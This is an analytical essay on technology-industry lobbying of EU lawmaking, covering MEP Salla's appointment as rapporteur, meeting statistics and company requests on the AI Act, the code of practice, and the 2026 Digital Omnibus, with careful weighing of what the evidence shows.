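The seven groups' most specific complaint in the letter is that Salla did not declare her work for Meta as a potential conflict of interest, which they say the Parliament's code of conduct required. Rapporteurs must state whether they are aware of a conflict, and Salla's *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (2026), dated 12 February, offers one statement for yes and one for no. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario that declaring a conflict would have triggered a committee vote. He said Salla might have won the vote, but MEPs would have discussed her past openly.

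Salla told the same reporters that she had followed the Parliament's rules, that all her meetings with companies were public, and that she had sold her Meta shares in 2023 and had had no ties to the company since. In an interview for Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026), she also denied any bias. Her reply deals well with the suspicion that she could profit personally from the law, but less well with the letter's other concern, that former colleagues may find it easier to reach and persuade her. However, her published meetings, 23 with 21 different American companies in 16 months, do not suggest that Meta dominates her diary.

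Other MEPs disagreed about whether Salla's experience was a problem. Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green on the committee, called the appointment "unacceptable" in The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*. Yvan Verougstraete, a liberal and one of the committee's vice-chairs, thought it raised legitimate questions and wanted "extra vigilance", but said that inside knowledge of the platforms could be "an asset" in regulating them. His argument has some merit, since TI EU's own director in 2021 had worked for Big Tech clients before he co-wrote a report criticising their lobbying. But it depends on how Salla uses what she knows, and a vote on her appointment would have let the committee question her about that before she started.

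The letter had not led to her removal by June 2026, when Vranken still described her as in charge of the file. The Parliament had still not settled its position that autumn. In October the privacy group noyb graded more than 1,000 of the amendments proposed by MEPs, and its *Ranking* placed the EPP last among the political groups on privacy. noyb campaigns against the proposal, so its grades reflect its own view of what privacy requires. The grades also cover the whole group, and many of its MEPs might have proposed the same amendments under a different rapporteur.

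Salla had no part in the negotiations between national governments. On 21 October they agreed a position that would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. People would keep a right to object. The governments did not adopt the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. If the Parliament agrees to similar rules on AI training, that will suit Meta, but it will not by itself be evidence that Salla, a former Meta lobbyist, brought it about.

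Rudl expected the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, but that date now looks less certain. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that disagreements inside the EPP had led the Parliament to pause its talks. The confederation wants the simplification to go ahead. If its account is right, Salla had not yet secured agreement within her own group, let alone the whole Parliament.

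### An EU ethics body

Kergueno and colleagues wanted an independent body to monitor cases like these. In May 2024 eight EU institutions and bodies, including the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, signed an agreement to create one with a much narrower role. Its main task is to write common minimum standards of conduct. If an institution asks, independent experts can advise it on a member's declaration of interests, but the body cannot open its own investigations or punish anyone.

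The agreement covers the institutions' members, such as Commissioners and MEPs, but not their staff. It would therefore not have covered Salla's move from the Commission's think tank to Facebook. It would cover her appointment as rapporteur, but the experts could give an opinion on her declaration only if the Parliament asked for one.

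## What the report can and cannot say about the AI Act

"Deep pockets, open doors" contains no findings on the AI Act, because the Commission proposed the law two months after the report came out. It shows that AI was already among the main subjects of the five companies' published meetings with MEPs. Other research indicates that technology companies were already lobbying on the future law by then. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) describes how they pressed the Commission during drafting to let makers of high-risk AI systems assess their own systems.

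The report is therefore useful as a baseline, but later writers have sometimes credited Transparency International with showing more than that. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, December 2023), Jascha Bareis wrote that reports by Corporate Europe Observatory and Transparency International show how Big Tech was "blocking and watering down AI regulation". He doesn't name the Transparency International report, and he credits the figures that follow to Corporate Europe Observatory. If he meant the 2021 report, it cannot support his claim, because there was no AI law to water down when TI EU wrote it.

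Most of the evidence on AI Act lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl. Both are campaign groups, and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory wants the EU to restrict Big Tech's lobbying much as governments restricted the tobacco industry's. The groups' counts and documents are easier to trust than their conclusions, partly because the groups have published many of the documents in full.

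### Meetings about AI in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, from November 2023, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. MEPs had published 277 meetings on AI by mid-October, 185 of them with industry. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gives the corporate shares as 86% and 66%, both rounded down.

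The 86% is close to the 84% that TI EU found for digital policy under Juncker and higher than the 75% under von der Leyen, but the two organisations selected their meetings differently. TI EU counted meetings by portfolio, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted only those about AI. The difference from the Juncker figure also means little with just 97 meetings, since the corporate share would have been below 84% if three of the industry meetings had been with charities. The gap from 75% is larger, at 11 meetings, but much of it may come from Commissioner Jourová's unusually balanced portfolio, which lowered TI EU's figure. Business probably dominated the Commission's meetings on AI about as much as those on digital policy in general.

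The 2021 report has no figure comparable to the 66% for MEPs, because Kergueno and colleagues could not sort the Parliament's meetings by type of lobbyist. It is better to compare the 66% with Corporate Europe Observatory's own figure of 56% for 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% in 2019–2022 to about 10% in 2023. The rest of the 2023 meetings, roughly a quarter, were with academics, public bodies or lobbyists whom the researchers could not classify. The researchers found the meetings by searching for terms such as "artificial intelligence", so they would have missed any that an MEP had described only as an exchange of views.

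MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month, just as the Parliament's negotiators were proposing strict rules for systems such as ChatGPT. The Commission's meetings on AI peaked after the Parliament settled its position in June. Lobbyists evidently went to whichever institution was due to decide next. A large number of meetings before a decision may therefore mean only that the decision was important, not that the lobbying changed it.

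OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined the top lobbyists in 2023, when it had seven meetings with MEPs. By 2026 Kitson listed it among the American companies with the most Commission meetings since the start of 2025, along with the chipmaker Nvidia and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He does not give the number or subject of their meetings, and Nvidia may have discussed chips and data centres more than the AI Act. But a new study limited to the five companies covered in 2021 would miss some of the most active lobbyists on AI.

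### What the companies asked for in 2023

TI EU defines influence as undue if it is opaque and disproportionate and leads to decisions that serve private interests. The evidence of opacity and disproportion is fairly strong for the AI Act. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Corporate Europe Observatory needed freedom of information requests to the Swedish government to find out what companies had sent to member states. One of the documents was a 134-page table from Meta, and few charities have the staff to produce anything similar. The table copied the layout of the negotiators' own working document but had a column headed "Meta's suggestion" in place of the compromise text.

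It is much harder to establish whether the lobbying changed decisions. A researcher would need to compare all of a company's requests, including the unsuccessful ones, with the final law. Internal records of why the negotiators chose a particular wording would help, but the researcher would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a government that wanted the same change for its own reasons. Even if the researcher proved that a company had changed the law, people could still disagree about whose interests the change served.

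The position papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained allow part of this comparison. The table lists some of the requests in them beside the AI Act as published in July 2024.

| Request in 2023 | Made by | Did the AI Act grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| No separate tier for the most advanced models | Google | No. Models with "systemic risk" have extra duties |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No. Companies must publish a summary of their training content |
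| Transparency rules only for images, audio and video, or only for deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | No. The duty to mark AI-generated content also covers text |
| No references to independent experts | Microsoft | Largely. Companies may test their models themselves |
| Reporting on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Partly. Companies must document energy use |
| Companies judge whether their own systems are high-risk | Microsoft and others | Largely, under conditions set in the law |

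The companies lost on some important points and won on others. The six requests are only examples, and they differ too much in importance to combine into a score. The last request may matter most, because a company that decides its system is not high-risk avoids most of the law's requirements. The Parliament's legal service had warned that an earlier version of this exemption left companies too much room to decide for themselves.

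A company's request can also match the law because the company followed the negotiators. Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" dated 13 October 2023, arguing that the rules should cover only the most capable models. Four days later, the press first reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, which is plausible. But if Microsoft was adapting its requests to what the negotiators already planned, a later match with the law would be better evidence that Microsoft was well informed than that it influenced the law.

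Whether the companies weakened the rules on general-purpose models depends on which earlier proposal the final rules are compared with. In March 2023 the Parliament's two rapporteurs proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June the Parliament had replaced this with lighter duties for "foundation models", the term then in use for models that can serve many purposes. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying that spring, although Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, had objected from the start that the proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, and the Parliament and the Council added one. Big Tech therefore did much better than it would have under the rapporteurs' proposal, but ended up with more obligations than the Commission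 had proposed.

France, Germany and Italy nearly removed those obligations in November 2023. They rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Google and Microsoft would have benefited, but the three governments had industrial reasons of their own. France hoped that Mistral AI, founded that May, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies opposed the rules.

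Corporate Europe Observatory points out that Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta and that Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had invested in it. But Mistral was a young company with few staff and had its own obvious interest in avoiding costly rules, so these ties do not make it a front for Big Tech. The French government would probably have listened to it even if Google had never lobbied in Brussels. The three governments' resistance, which failed to keep the obligations out of the law, is therefore better evidence of business influence than of Big Tech's influence in particular.

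*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, compared lobby groups' positions with the outcomes of 70 Commission proposals and found that business was on average less successful than citizen groups. One reason was that companies were often defending existing rules that the Commission and Parliament wanted to change. The AI Act began in much the same way, with the Commission proposing rules where few existed. By 2025, however, the Commission wanted to loosen the law, so companies no longer had to work against the Commission.

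### The code of practice and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act left many details of the rules on general-purpose models to a code of practice. According to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported, using interviews and lobby papers, that developers of large models had been invited to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American technology companies took part. Charities, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to voting on questions and comments with emojis in an online tool.

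The Commission denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for developers, though there was a practical reason to hold them, since the code was meant to regulate those companies. The two groups also concluded that the companies had weakened the rules, but they published before the code was final, so they could not compare the companies' requests with the finished text. By then, the US government had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Its pressure is another possible explanation for any weakening, but not a fully independent one, because the US government may have been acting partly on the companies' behalf.

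The Digital Omnibus on AI is a clearer case of the law being weakened. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, used in areas such as recruitment, education and policing, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

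The official reasons for the delay are credible. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first standard until October 2026. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the law, as the head of an association of testing companies complained in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large companies and their paid consultants tended to lead the work on standards. That is a reason to examine the standards' content, but it does not show that the companies delayed them.

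The delay helps every company that makes or uses high-risk AI, from recruiters to insurers, and Big Tech was not the main beneficiary. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and their competitors, have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not change that date. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, more power over them, and it banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

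Critics disagree about how much the omnibus changed. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the standards, overlapping authorities and unclear tests that made the law hard to follow mostly remain. She thinks the AI Act regulates too much and that the omnibus gave companies too little relief. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* describes the same law as deregulation, because it postpones important safeguards that had not yet taken effect. Raposo is right that most of the text survived, but the postponed safeguards will do little for someone whom a recruitment system wrongly rejects in 2027.

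*How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's demands article by article. It covers the wider omnibus package, including the proposed changes to privacy law. Seven of the eight major changes the two groups examined were close to the positions of Big Tech and its associations, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). The two groups thought that lobbying by insurers had been decisive for the rules on automated decisions.

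The Commission's proposals match some lobbying requests more closely than others. DigitalEurope, one of Big Tech's associations, asked the Commission to clarify that data with names replaced by codes are not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The Commission proposed almost exactly that, though national governments left it out of their position in October 2026. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that would take "disproportionate effort" to answer. The Commission instead proposed to let companies refuse people who "abuse" the right to see their data. Either rule would help Google, but they are different, and the German government had also lobbied for the one the Commission proposed.

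The comparison also starts from the changes the Commission proposed and looks for companies that wanted them, so it can easily miss requests that failed. An industry group complained to Euronews that the omnibus had not raised the computing threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, or fixed copyright wording that the group considered faulty. A full list of requests would give a lower success rate than seven out of eight, though nobody knows how much lower.

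The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the January 2026 analysis, and none did, according to the Centre's *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies*. Their silence does not mean they accept the findings, and their position papers gave reasons for many of their requests. Microsoft, for example, called the copyright disclosure rules "disproportionate and burdensome". Apple, Snap, TikTok and several trade associations rejected claims made in another Corporate Europe Observatory report, on lobbying against a planned consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act.

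### TI EU's study of the sustainability omnibus

TI EU has not made a comparable study of the AI Act, but *By invitation only*, its October 2026 report on the sustainability law Omnibus I, shows how one might be done. Kergueno and colleagues compared the main decision-makers' meetings with the positions of the lobbyists they met, and compared both with the final law. Of these three sources, the 2021 report used only meetings.

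At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations listed for the Commission's February 2025 roundtable represented business. Only 13, or 12%, were NGOs, the same as civil society's share of senior Commission meetings on AI in 2023. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner responsible for simplification, disclosed 12 meetings with lobbyists between taking office in December 2024 and presenting the proposal in late February. A third were with organisations based outside the EU or representing American business. The Commission justified the law as relief for small and medium-sized companies, yet these companies and their associations had less than 4% of the meetings held by Dombrovskis, his cabinet and the Parliament's rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn, over the whole term.

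The final directive, adopted in February 2026, reduced the scope of the reporting and supply-chain duties and removed the obligation to adopt a climate transition plan. Kergueno and colleagues describe this outcome as close to the demands of a narrow group of companies. Their most striking evidence comes from one of those companies, ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that the EU had "modified" the law on supply chains "because of our advocacy". A count of meetings could not provide this kind of evidence, but a company has reason to exaggerate what its lobbying achieved.

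*Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026) reports that the Commission disputes TI EU's criticism. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, had already found maladministration in November 2025. But a flawed procedure does not prove that the lobbyists determined the result. Von der Leyen first mentioned the omnibus in November 2024, three months before the roundtable, so the roundtable cannot have given the Commission the idea of reopening the law, though its participants may have shaped the law's contents.
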